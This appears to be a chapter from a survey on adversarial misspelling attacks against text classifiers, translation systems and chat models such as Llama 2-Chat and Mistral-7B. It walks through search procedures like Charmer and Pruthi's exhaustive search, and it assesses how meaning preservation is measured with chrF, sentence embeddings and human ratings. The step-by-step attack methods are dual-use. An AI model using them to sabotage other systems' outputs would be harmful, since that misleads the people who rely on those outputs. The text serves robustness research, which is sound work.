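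In a model that reads whole words, all out-of-vocabulary words have the same vector. Michel and colleagues therefore use the formula only to choose which word to misspell, and they choose the misspelling at random. The letters still affect the output somewhat, because they let the system copy an unknown source word into its translation. They repeat this process until they have altered three words. By their measures, CharSwap kept the source sentence closer to the original than unrestricted replacement did.

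### Trying every permitted edit

To measure the worst case, Pruthi and colleagues test every permitted edit rather than estimating which ones matter. They submit each edited sentence to the classifier until one changes the predicted label. If none does, they keep the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and try every permitted edit on the remaining words.

Their limits keep this manageable because they allow changes only to inner letters and exclude very common words and words under four letters. Suppose the tester allows only swaps and the review is "A warm and funny film". "A" and "and" are off limits. "Warm" and "film" each have one pair of inner letters to swap. "Funny" has two, but swapping its two n's changes nothing, so there are three versions to try. The confidences in this table are invented.

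| Round | Text submitted | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| – | A warm and funny film | 0.94 |
| 1 | A wram and funny film | 0.81 |
| 1 | A warm and fnuny film | 0.58 |
| 1 | A warm and funny flim | 0.93 |
| 2 | A warm and fnuny flim | 0.55 |
| 2 | A wram and fnuny film | 0.41 |

No single swap takes the confidence below 0.5, so the classifier withstands the one-edit test. The search keeps the most damaging swap, "fnuny", and in the second round finds that adding "wram" changes the label to negative. It never tests "A wram and funny flim". If only that pair had worked, the search would have missed it, and the classifier would have seemed more robust than it is. The accuracy this method measures is therefore exact for one edit, because the search tries every swap, but only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for two or more.

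Pruthi and colleagues ran the test on a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without misspellings, it classified 90.3 percent of the reviews correctly.

| Permitted edit | Accuracy after one edit | Accuracy after two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Deletion | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Neighbouring-key substitution | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Insertion | 46.2% | 26.4% |
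| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% |

One well-chosen edit is enough to lower BERT's accuracy below the roughly 50 percent that guessing would give on a task with two labels. In a test on 200 examples, the same kind of search lowered BERT's accuracy at recognizing paraphrases from 89 to 60 percent with one edit and to 31 percent with two.

Much of the difference between the edits comes from the number of options. "A warm and funny film" allows three swaps, but about 250 insertions of a lower-case letter. Insertions do so much damage that permitting the other three types as well lowers the accuracy by only another 0.4 points. (The input format of the model also affects the results, and models that read whole words lost less accuracy than BERT.)

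The figure for swaps is the most reliable measure of the model's own failings, because the reading experiments give the best evidence that people can read words with inner letters swapped. Still, people seem to read well enough with one or two of the other edits. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 altered reviews that the classifier got wrong and found that 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. As with HotFlip, this check tests whether the label is preserved, not the full meaning.

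### Testing positions before letters

Trying every edit is slow for long texts. Charmer, a search method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, first finds the sensitive places and then tries different characters only there.

A "place" here can be a character or a gap. The word "film" has four letters and five gaps, counting the ones at either end, so it has nine places. Putting a character in a gap is an insertion, putting one over a letter is a substitution, and blanking out a letter is a deletion. Every single edit in Levenshtein's sense is one of these, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 places to consider. Charmer then proceeds as follows:

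1. Put a space in each place in turn and record the model's loss. If the place already holds a space, delete it.
2. Keep the 20 places where the loss was highest.
3. In each of them, try a deletion and every character that occurs in the dataset.
4. Keep the altered text with the highest loss. If the model now errs, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new text, up to a limit of ten edits (20 for long news items).

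The loss for a text S with the correct label y is

L = max over ŷ ≠ y of f(S)_ŷ − f(S)_y

where f(S)_ŷ is the model's score for the label ŷ. It is the score of the strongest wrong label minus that of the right one, so it reaches zero as soon as the model is about to err.

Film reviews in the test data have an average of 214 places where an edit could be made. If the alphabet had 60 characters, trying every character in every place would take about 13,000 queries for each edit. Charmer would need 214 queries to test the places and 1,220 to try the characters in the 20 it keeps, about a ninth as many in total. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 because keeping more places improved the results only slightly. Picking 20 places at random worked much worse, and testing all the places first added only about a quarter of a second.

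The retesting in step 1 improves on methods that rank the words only once, at the start. After one misspelling, the model may depend more heavily on a word that hardly mattered before. Charmer can adjust for this, while DeepWordBug continues through its original list.

The paper tests Charmer and older methods on the same BERT sentiment model, which is fairer than comparing each method's original results. The comparison includes TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms. Charmer-Fast is a version of Charmer that keeps only one position per round.

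| Method | Attack success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| Search of Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.90 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |

Charmer found a successful misspelling for every review that the model had classified correctly, and needed fewer than two edits on average. The search of Pruthi and colleagues came fairly close on these reviews, but not on every task. In one test where BERT classifies whether one short sentence follows from another, their search succeeded on 57.6 percent of the texts, while Charmer succeeded on all of them. On news items, their search succeeded on 90 percent of the texts and took 49 seconds per text, compared with 98.5 percent and 9 seconds for Charmer.

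TextFooler averages 17 edits, but it replaces whole words, so the number of letters changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "film" to "movie" takes several edits and preserves the meaning, while changing "now" to "not" takes one and alters it. The table shows that misspellings can do at least as much damage as synonyms with far less visible change to the text, but not which method better preserves the meaning.

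TextBugger came last in the comparison, although it beat DeepWordBug on all ten systems in its own paper. The most likely explanation is that TextBugger's similarity check rejects altered texts that DeepWordBug would accept. If so, DeepWordBug leads partly because its standard is looser. The comparison used each older method's default settings, so the methods also differ in which edits they allow and how many.

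This matters for Charmer too, because it can change first and last letters, short words, spaces and punctuation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that an edit may destroy the meaning of a single word, provided the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. But they also ran Charmer under limits much like those of Pruthi and colleagues: no changes to first or last letters, none to words under four characters, only lower-case English letters, and no more than one edit per word. It still succeeded on 96.65 percent of the reviews, with 1.86 edits on average. So its success against this undefended model owes little to the extra freedom. (The limits matter much more when a spelling corrector protects the model.)

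That result is probably the best evidence in this group that BERT's weakness is real. The method finds a damaging misspelling for nearly every review, seldom needs more than two or three edits, and leaves the outer letters unchanged. But the limits permit substitutions and insertions, so the result is weaker evidence about inner swaps than the 64.1 percent in Pruthi and colleagues' test.

### Searches on large language models

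Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. They placed each film review inside a prompt that asked for its sentiment and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Because each query to such a model takes a lot of computation, they used Charmer-Fast with a preliminary step. They masked each token in turn to find the important ones, then searched only those for places to edit.

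Charmer-Fast succeeded on 95.47 percent of the reviews, with 2.55 edits on average. TextFooler succeeded on 85.79 percent with 20.91 edits, and DeepWordBug on 50.82 percent with 5.24. At the time, this showed that a model about sixty times the size of BERT had much the same weakness. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models cope much better with words split into unfamiliar pieces. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that Qwen3-30B solved 93.5 percent of school mathematics problems when the words were randomly cut into fragments, compared with 94.1 percent normally. However, that test used random cuts rather than searching for the most damaging ones.

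Unlike classifying a review, which takes one word, solving a reasoning problem takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, designed a search method for attacking models on such problems. It uses gradients to find the most influential words in the question, then makes a batch of altered questions, each with one random typo in one of those words. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. The program keeps the best version in the batch and repeats the process for as many edits as the tester wants.

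The best version, which Gan and colleagues keep, is the one that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." They use this criterion because a question can have many wrong answers, so there is no single wrong label to aim for. The model doesn't have to give that reply. They treat its probability as a sign that the model is becoming less able to handle the question, and then measure whether the model's actual answer is correct.

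On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Mistral-7B fell from 43.7 percent to 38.6 with one edit, 27.1 with four and 19.2 with eight. Four random typos lowered it only to 39.2 percent. The altered questions also lowered the accuracy of models that were not used in the search. Four edits chosen on Mistral-7B reduced the accuracy of the larger Mixtral-8×7B from 68.5 to 57.9 percent. A model whose parameters are secret can therefore be tested with edits chosen on another model, although these will understate its worst case.

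Gan and colleagues exclude numbers from the doubled-letter typo because, they say, people notice such errors, but they describe no such exception for the other typos. If the search can drop or replace digits, some of the altered problems behind these figures may have a different correct answer, as with the swapped digits in Zhu and colleagues' test.

The paper also reports that DeepWordBug lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. But DeepWordBug could alter only the instructions around the question, while the new method altered the question itself, so this is not a fair comparison of search methods.

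Most of these searches rely on the model's output probabilities, which many commercial chat models do not return. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead asks the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. It adapts TextBugger and a simpler search that uses common typos, mainly by replacing the class probability with the stated confidence. The search can then run through an ordinary chat interface, but a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how close it is to an error.

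Other recent work mostly reuses older designs. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies Charmer's single-character edits to the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) adapts HotFlip to large language models. It picks places in the text at random, uses the gradient to list the 50 most promising replacement tokens for each, and then tests those directly, which corrects some of the errors in the gradient's estimates. It accepts a replacement only if it makes the text less probable according to the model. Because the search replaces whole tokens and doesn't require the new token to resemble the old one, it measures sensitivity to changed text in general rather than to misspellings.

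Sperduti and Moreo found that research on misspellings has declined since large language models arrived, and they suggest that the cost of experiments is one reason few new remedies have appeared. Cost also limits searches for which letters to change, since a thousand queries per edit takes little compute on a copy of BERT but much more on a large model that writes out its reasoning before each answer.

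*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out another limit, which is that most of these methods were made for alphabetic writing. Japanese typists usually enter sounds, which software converts into characters, so a slip can produce a wrong but correctly formed character. None of the edits in DeepWordBug or the search of Pruthi and colleagues imitates this kind of error, and a search built for Japanese would need its own list of permitted errors.

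## How is meaning preservation measured?

A tester who finds a misspelling that breaks a model must also show that the text still means the same thing. Most search methods handle this with rules fixed in advance, such as a limit on edit distance or a ban on moving first letters. Michel and colleagues instead measure meaning preservation for each sentence, comparing the meaning lost from the input with the meaning lost from the output.

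### Scoring both sides

Suppose a system translates a French sentence x into English, and y is a human reference translation. Call the system's own translation y_M. An attacker changes x into x̂, which the system translates as ŷ_M. The framework needs two similarity scores, each between 0 and 1. One, s_src, compares the two French sentences. The other, s_tgt, compares an English output with the reference. The damage to the translation is the share of its score that it loses:

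d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

If the score stays the same or rises, the damage counts as 0. Michel and colleagues use the relative loss because some languages are easier to translate than others. In a hypothetical example, a French system that falls from 0.60 to 0.45 loses more points than a Czech system that falls from 0.40 to 0.30, but both lose a quarter of their score.

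The success of the attack is the sum of source similarity and damage:

S = s_src + d_tgt

S exceeds 1 exactly when d_tgt exceeds 1 − s_src, meaning the output has lost more than the input. In the first chapter's example about lawsuits, where three misspellings reduced a whole English sentence to "de plus", the source similarity is 0.81 and the damage is 0.84, giving a success of 1.65.

An attack that leaves the sentence unchanged has a source similarity of 1 and does no damage, so S = 1. An attack that substitutes an unrelated sentence has a source similarity near 0 and damage near 1, so S is again about 1. A method with an average S of 1.00 therefore does no better on this measure than either of these.

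Adding the two numbers gives source similarity and the translation score equal weight, and there is no particular reason to weight them equally. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is needed, which seems right.

The framework also works for other tasks. With a classifier, the damage is 1 if the label becomes wrong and 0 otherwise, and the threshold for success has to change accordingly. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, mentions later work that adapted the framework to semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning) or used its similarity measures as rewards for training an attacker.

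### Asking people

None of this says how to obtain the similarity scores. The obvious way is to ask people who speak the language, and Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for the purpose. Raters see two sentences and judge how similar their meanings are:

| Rating | Meaning of the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different, or one sentence makes no sense |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
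| 2 | Some of the key information differs |
| 3 | Same key information, different details |
| 4 | Essentially the same, but with some unnatural expressions |
| 5 | Essentially the same, and both sentences are well formed |

The top and bottom levels also depend on how well formed the sentences are, because Michel and colleagues wanted to rule out nonsense and to separate clean paraphrases from noisy ones, such as those with typos. On a literal reading of the scale, "Puorquoi faire cela ?" should get a 4, since it means the same as the original but isn't well-formed French.

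Raters received no special instructions about typos. One rater might regard "Puorquoi" as an unnatural expression and give a 4, while another might overlook the typo and give a 5. A strict rater could even decide that a sentence containing a non-word makes no sense. The ratings therefore mix judgements about meaning with attitudes to spelling, which is awkward when testing misspellings.

Morris and colleagues have a different complaint about rating studies, which is that people asked how "similar" two texts are may call them similar just because only a few words differ. They would rather ask whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. The complaint applies only partly to the French study, because its question does mention meaning. But it matters most when two sentences are almost identical letter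 by letter, as a sentence and its misspelled version are.

### Counting shared letters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most studies use an automatic measure. BLEU is a poor choice for misspellings because it counts only exact word matches and therefore penalizes replacing "problem" with "porblem" as much as replacing it with "banana". METEOR, another measure from translation research, also matches words that share a stem or have similar meanings, but this doesn't help with typos.

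chrF compares short runs of characters instead of words, so a misspelled word still gets partial credit. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Remove the spaces and list every run of one character in each text, then every run of two, and so on up to six.
2. For each length, work out what share of the altered text's runs also occur in the original (precision) and what share of the original's runs also occur in the altered text (recall).
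3. Average the six precisions to get P and the six recalls to get R.
4. Combine them:

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Michel and colleagues set β to 2, which gives recall more weight. For "problem" and "porblem", the counts are:

| Length of run | Shared runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 (bl, le, em) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 (ble, lem) | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 (blem) | 0.25 |
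| 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The average is 0.36. Both words have seven letters, so precision and recall are equal and chrF is also 0.36. This is low for such a readable misspelling, but in a sentence the unchanged words raise the score.

Unlike edit distance, chrF separates "porblem" from the much harder "prkylem", which scores only 0.24.

chrF does worse on the position of a swap. "Rpoblem" scores 0.52, well above "porblem", because a swap at the edge of a word breaks fewer runs of characters than one in the middle. Yet swaps at the beginning of a word slow readers most. In a full sentence, the runs continue into neighbouring words, so chrF treats all positions about equally, which still doesn't reflect the greater difficulty of swaps at the beginning.

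### Does chrF agree with people?

Michel and colleagues tested the three measures against human ratings, using three attacks on a French-to-English system. The first was CharSwap, their letter-swapping method, and the second was the unconstrained search, which can put any word anywhere. The third could replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors in the translation system lie closest to its own. These neighbours are often related in meaning, but not always. This attack replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and "aussi" ("this", in "this fast") with "plsu", a typo for "plus" ("more") that was in the vocabulary.

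People rated 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, 300 for each attack, split equally among sentences with one, two and three changed words. They also rated 1,200 English pairs, each containing a reference translation and the system's translation. The system had translated an altered sentence in 900 of these pairs and an unaltered one in the other 300. Two people rated each pair independently, and an expert decided whenever they disagreed.

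The table shows each measure's correlation with the final ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Ratings | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (original and altered input) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English (reference and output) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came first in both languages, though its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. Michel and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. METEOR has better synonym data for English, and the French pairs include many misspellings, which measures based on words handle badly.

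chrF falls as more words change, but that alone does not explain why it does well. When Michel and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for sentences with one, two and three changed words, chrF still had the highest each time, at 0.486, 0.588 and 0.560.

Although chrF is the best of the three, it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the French ratings (the correlation is 0.586, and 0.586² ≈ 0.34) and about a quarter in the English ratings. That may be enough to compare averages over thousands of sentences, but it's a weak basis for deciding whether a particular sentence has kept its meaning.

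### Which attack does best?

Michel and colleagues then used chrF for both halves of the framework and let each attack change three words per sentence. These are the results for a French-to-English system that reads whole words and uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Attack | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
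| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |

CharSwap was the only attack that did clearly better than leaving the sentence unchanged. This was also true for the other systems in the study, which translated from French, German or Czech, used an LSTM or the newer Transformer design, and took words or pieces of words as input. Across all twelve combinations, CharSwap scored between 1.03 and 1.10, the unconstrained search between 0.93 and 1.01, and nearest neighbours between 0.91 and 0.98.

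CharSwap ranks first because of its source-side score. It damaged the French system's translations slightly less than the unconstrained search did, but preserved much more of the input, as measured by chrF. The ranking could be wrong if chrF overstates how well misspellings preserve meaning compared with whole-word changes.

### Reasons to doubt the ranking

chrF would be expected to favour CharSwap, because most of the letters in a misspelled word survive. A synonym may share no letters with the original at all, yet preserve the meaning better. Michel and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They report that when they measured source similarity with METEOR, nearest neighbours came out ahead of CharSwap in Czech and German, though not in French.

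They reply that chrF agrees with human raters better than METEOR does even on the nearest-neighbour pairs, where METEOR should have the advantage (correlations of 0.606 and 0.584). This supports their case a little, but the gap is small and they do not mark it as statistically significant. The evidence also comes entirely from French, the one source language where the two measures gave the same ranking. Nobody rated the Czech or German sentences, so the study can't show which measure is right about them.

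chrF is also least reliable on the very pairs that matter here. On the CharSwap pairs alone, its correlation with the ratings drops to 0.383, which accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation. METEOR (0.319) and BLEU (0.274) do worse still. Michel and colleagues point out that these smaller samples give less certain figures and that the order of the three measures stays the same.

The low correlation for CharSwap, 0.383, could occur even if the misspellings preserve meaning almost perfectly. If raters gave nearly every CharSwap pair a 4, the ratings would vary too little for chrF to predict them well. The average human rating for each attack would show whether this happened and would test the central claim far more directly than any correlation, but the paper reports only the correlations.

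The paper also reports that 90 percent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 have a chrF above 0.78. The CharSwap average of 0.866 is well above that threshold, and the other two averages are below it. This is encouraging, but a test of meaning would need to show that pairs scoring above 0.78 usually have the same meaning, and the 90 percent figure shows only the converse.

chrF can give a higher score to an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning than to a misspelling that preserves it. In "the patient is now recovering", misspelling "patient" as "pateint" gives a chrF of 0.81, while changing "now" to "not" gives 0.84, because replacing one letter breaks slightly fewer runs of characters than swapping two. Both edits pass the 0.78 threshold. CharSwap would reject "not" because it is in the vocabulary, so in this study the vocabulary check blocks a change in meaning that chrF allows.

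In Michel and colleagues' example of a failed attack, CharSwap changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." ("This was in July 1969.") to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969." The source similarity is only 0.54 because two swaps disrupt a large share of the character sequences in such a short sentence. But a French reader would probably recognize both altered words fairly easily.

The damage is 0, although the system's translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", which omits the month and is no longer a proper sentence. The reference is "This is from July, 1969.", so matching "This is" makes up for the missing "July". The broken translation has a chrF of about 0.35, compared with 0.34 for the good one. The attack's success is therefore 0.54, though a human judge might well have called it effective.

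Part of the trouble is that the framework compares each output with a reference that may use quite different words. Sperduti and Moreo describe an alternative that Anastasopoulos proposed in 2019, which compares the system's two outputs with each other. A perfectly robust system would translate the clean and the misspelled sentence identically, so any difference between the outputs counts against it. That would have caught the missing month. (It would also count harmless rewordings as damage, unless the similarity measure could recognize them.)

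### Comparing sentences as vectors

Morris and colleagues argue that chrF, METEOR and BLEU belong with edit distance, as measures of overlap between strings instead of meaning. For meaning they prefer sentence encoders, which are models that turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training places sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

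cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On a standard collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity by people, the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with the human ratings, and those of a version of BERT trained for the task had a correlation of 0.865. These figures are much higher than chrF's 0.586, but they come from ordinary sentences. An encoder that does well on clean text may do badly on misspelled text, for the same reasons that the models under attack do.

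Abad Rocamora and colleagues report both edit distance and embedding similarity for the attacks they compared, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two measures rank the attacks quite differently. These are some of their results for BERT on news items:

| Attack | What it changes | Average edit distance | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Search of Pruthi and colleagues | characters | 6.25 | 0.86 |
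| DeepWordBug | characters | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| BAE-R | words | 15.07 | 0.97 |
| TextFooler | words | 53.18 | 0.84 |

DeepWordBug makes less than a quarter as many edits as TextFooler, but its texts score lower on similarity to the originals. Which attack changes the text less therefore depends on the measure. Charmer does well on both measures, which makes a stronger case for it than either result would alone.

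TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder during its search to discard candidates whose similarity is too low. Its similarity score in this table is partly a result of that filter, so it is poor evidence that its synonyms keep the meaning. BAE-R, which replaces words with ones BERT predicts will fit the context, has the highest similarity score, but a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. BAE-R also succeeded on only 17 percent of the items. If the averages cover only successful attacks, as they seem to, its score comes from the texts that were easiest to attack.

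Choosing a cut-off is hard too. Morris and colleagues concluded from human ratings of synonym attacks that the embedding similarity should be at least 0.98. Charmer's average is lower, at 0.95, even though it alters only a handful of characters in most news items. This doesn't show that Charmer changes the meaning, because a cut-off suits the encoder and the kind of edit used to set it. Setting one for misspellings would require new human ratings.

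### How newer measures treat typos

Recent results suggest that encoders often overestimate how much a typo changes a sentence's meaning. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) includes 3,500 sentence pairs for testing how models respond to small changes, and reports the average similarity for each kind of change, as measured by all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, widely used encoder.

| Change | Average edit distance | Embedding similarity |
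|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1.03 | 0.775 |
| Synonym ("happy" to "glad") | 5.89 | 0.828 |
| Spelling variant ("color" to "colour") | 1.20 | 0.956 |

Typos and spelling variants both change about one letter, but "colour" presumably appeared many times in the encoder's training data, while a random typo hardly ever did. The encoder's score seems to reflect how familiar the new spelling is as well as what the sentence means. A strict limit on this score would reject readable typos and accept some synonyms.

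In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested five commercial embedding models on long documents. They damaged the surface of each document in three ways: randomly capitalizing a quarter of the characters, deleting every tenth character, and replacing some vowels with digits ("e" with "3", for example). They also changed the content, for instance by shuffling all the words. A good measure should rate the documents with surface damage as closest to the originals, summaries as less close, and the documents with changed content as least close.

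All five models did badly. The best, Google's gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319 out of 1, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011. A similarity measure based on plain edit distance scored 0.333, higher than any of the models.

Goel and colleagues define the score in two ways, either as the share of documents that meet all three ranking conditions or as the average share over the three. Edit distance scored almost exactly one third on each of the three document collections. Under the second definition, a measure would get that score by always meeting one condition and never the other two. For edit distance, that condition is most likely that a damaged document stays closer to the original than a summary does. It would meet this condition simply because summaries are much shorter, so its score is not evidence that it handles typos better.

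This test also damages the text severely, since deleting every tenth character alters roughly every second word. Goel and colleagues assume that the meaning survives without checking this with readers. The low scores still show that these models rank changes very differently than their testers expected.

Measures that use embeddings to compare texts word by word have a similar problem. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that, of several kinds of damage to summaries, character-level edits lowered BERTScore the most. In translations, shuffling lowered it more than character-level edits did.

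These measures can also miss changes that alter the meaning. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raises BERTScore by 0.28 percent. *REBEAL* (2026) tested whether translation measures give a corrupted text a lower score than a clean one. chrF and BERTScore almost always did so for minor noise, but when one named entity was swapped for another, chrF failed in 98 percent of cases and BERTScore in 95 percent. Newer measures trained on human judgements did better, but even the best failed on about a quarter of swapped entities.

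A test of meaning preservation requires nearly the reverse. It should penalize a readable typo only slightly, but disqualify an altered text if a name or number has changed. Penalizing noise makes sense when judging translations, since a translation full of typos is a bad translation.

Using one language model to check attacks on another is also circular. Huang and Baldwin (2023) faced this problem in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, where they attacked the measures themselves. They altered translations until the score from BERTScore, or from one of two measures trained on human ratings (BLEURT and COMET), fell sharply. A sharp fall could mean that the measure had penalized the change too heavily, or that the meaning really had changed. Checking with a sentence encoder wouldn't settle this, because the encoder is much the same kind of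 model and could make the same mistake.

People rated how much meaning survived when few changes were made to the text. In 25 of 36 combinations of measure, attack and year of data, the automatic score fell significantly more than the human one. In one case, "a large pot" became "a large casserole", and COMET's score dropped by 2.4 standard deviations while the human rating dropped by about one.

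Misspellings caused relatively few of these sharp falls. DeepWordBug produced one for 7 to 18 percent of translations, while the best word-replacement attack produced one for about 99 percent when the measure was BERTScore. Huang and Baldwin conclude that the three measures seem insensitive to character-level changes, which fits poorly with the results for Indian languages. One possible reason is that they rejected any altered text to which the language model GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability than the original. Misspelled words usually get low probabilities, so the filter may have removed many of the misspellings that would have lowered the scores most.

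## When does a small spelling change alter the meaning?

A similarity score treats meaning as a single quantity, but papers on spelling attacks use "preserved" for at least four different conditions:

- readers can work out every word the writer meant
- the sentence as a whole keeps its sense
- the correct answer to the task, such as the sentiment of a review, stays the same
- readers don't notice that anyone has changed the text

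An edit can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The first example in this table comes from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers. The other examples are invented.

| Original | Altered | Words recoverable? | Sense kept? | Sentiment kept? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acting is amateurish | the acting is amateirish | yes | yes | yes | unlikely |
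| a charming film from France | a charming film form France | yes | yes | yes | possibly |
| superb, all 148 minutes of it | superb, all 184 minutes of it | no | no | yes | yes |
| the jokes are now funny | the jokes are not funny | no | no | no | yes |
| a dreary film | a dreay film | no | uncertain | uncertain | no |

"Dreay" meets even the strict limits of Pruthi and colleagues, but a reader who sees that a letter is missing still can't tell whether a "dreay" film is dreary or dreamy. In "a dreay, lifeless film", the word "lifeless" would show that "dreary" was meant.

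Whether an edit must escape readers' notice depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues point out that people who download an illegal PDF may know it has been altered and not care, as long as they can understand it. Gao and colleagues anticipate the objection that readers can see their misspellings, and reply that people still take the text to mean the same thing. They add that readability is subjective, but they believe most readers would understand their altered texts.

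*Adv-BERT* (2020) describes a direct test of whether people notice typos, in which ten people looked for them in 100 altered sentences, with three seconds for each. The time limit was set because the typos would be easy to find without it, so even a low detection rate would be weak evidence about careful readers. People's eyes may also react to errors that they don't consciously notice. Davis's page for the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit quotes M. J. Adams's 1990 book on learning to read, according to which the visual system "tends to catch the slightest misspelling".

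### Misspellings that are words

Readers can see that a non-word such as "amateirish" is a mistake and look for the word it resembles. When the misspelling is itself a real word, they have only the rest of the sentence to go on. In "a film form France", the grammar makes it clear that "form" should be "from". But "the study found a casual relationship" reads normally even if the writer meant "causal" and swapped two inner letters. The same kind of swap turns "trial" into "trail" and "there" into "three".

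Davis cites a 1996 study by Andrews which found that words like "salt" and "slat", which differ only by such a swap, are harder to read than other words. He also lists two more readings of Clive Tooth's sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", besides the ones about sherpas, shapers and seraphs. It could be about "sphaers" with "pinots" and "palets", or "sphears" with "potins" and "peltas". (The first noun in each is an old spelling of "spheres". The others are grapes, parts of a grass flower, copper alloys and shields.)

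Each of the three nouns therefore has five possible readings, and any combination is grammatical, so the sentence can be read in 125 ways. The only intact words, "The", "had" and "and", fit every reading. A reader who recognized "sherpas" might guess "pitons", but every word that could help identify another is itself scrambled.

Deletions and substitutions produce real words too. In one of Asthana and colleagues' examples, TextBugger removes a letter from "moron", so an abusive comment begins "YOu moon". In another, a search based on the method of Pruthi and colleagues changes one letter of a slur to produce "regarded". Both comments contain many other insults, so they are still abusive and the label still applies, although the reader may not recognize the original word.

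### How many English words collide?

Sentences like Tooth's are rare. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how often English words collide in this way. ("Typoglycemia" is a popular name for the ability to read scrambled words.) They found 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English.

Sperduti and Moreo kept the first and last letters of each word and put the inner letters in alphabetical order. "Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng", and so does every other scramble of its inner letters. If two words have the same sorted form, a reader who ignored the order of inner letters could not tell them apart. For comparison, they also sorted all the letters of each word, which makes "listen" and "silent" identical.

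| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that collide with another word | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Sorted forms that they share | 681 | 5,703 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 0.12% | 1.27% |
| Average occurrences of each colliding word | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| BERT's accuracy at choosing the right word | 96.58% | 97.01% |

The 0.12 percent figure understates how common collisions are in ordinary text because it gives every distinct word equal weight, and the colliding words include very common ones such as "from", "there" and "could" (which collides with "cloud"). Multiplying 1,372 words by 1,828 occurrences gives about 2.5 million, or one in forty words in the corpus. The same calculation gives more than a third of the corpus when all the letters are sorted.

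Telling colliding words apart therefore depends heavily on context, and the last row of the table measures how often context is enough. Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word and compared the scores that a standard BERT, with no extra training for the task, gave to the candidates. In "I am originally … New York", for example, BERT had to score "from" higher than "form". It was right 99.7 percent of the time for "form" and "from", and 99.9 percent for "could" and "cloud".

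Some pairs were much harder. BERT chose correctly between "spectre" and "sceptre" only 39.1 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It also chose "could" over "cloud" in a sentence about an ash cloud over Argentina, so some of its errors occur where a person would be unlikely to be confused.

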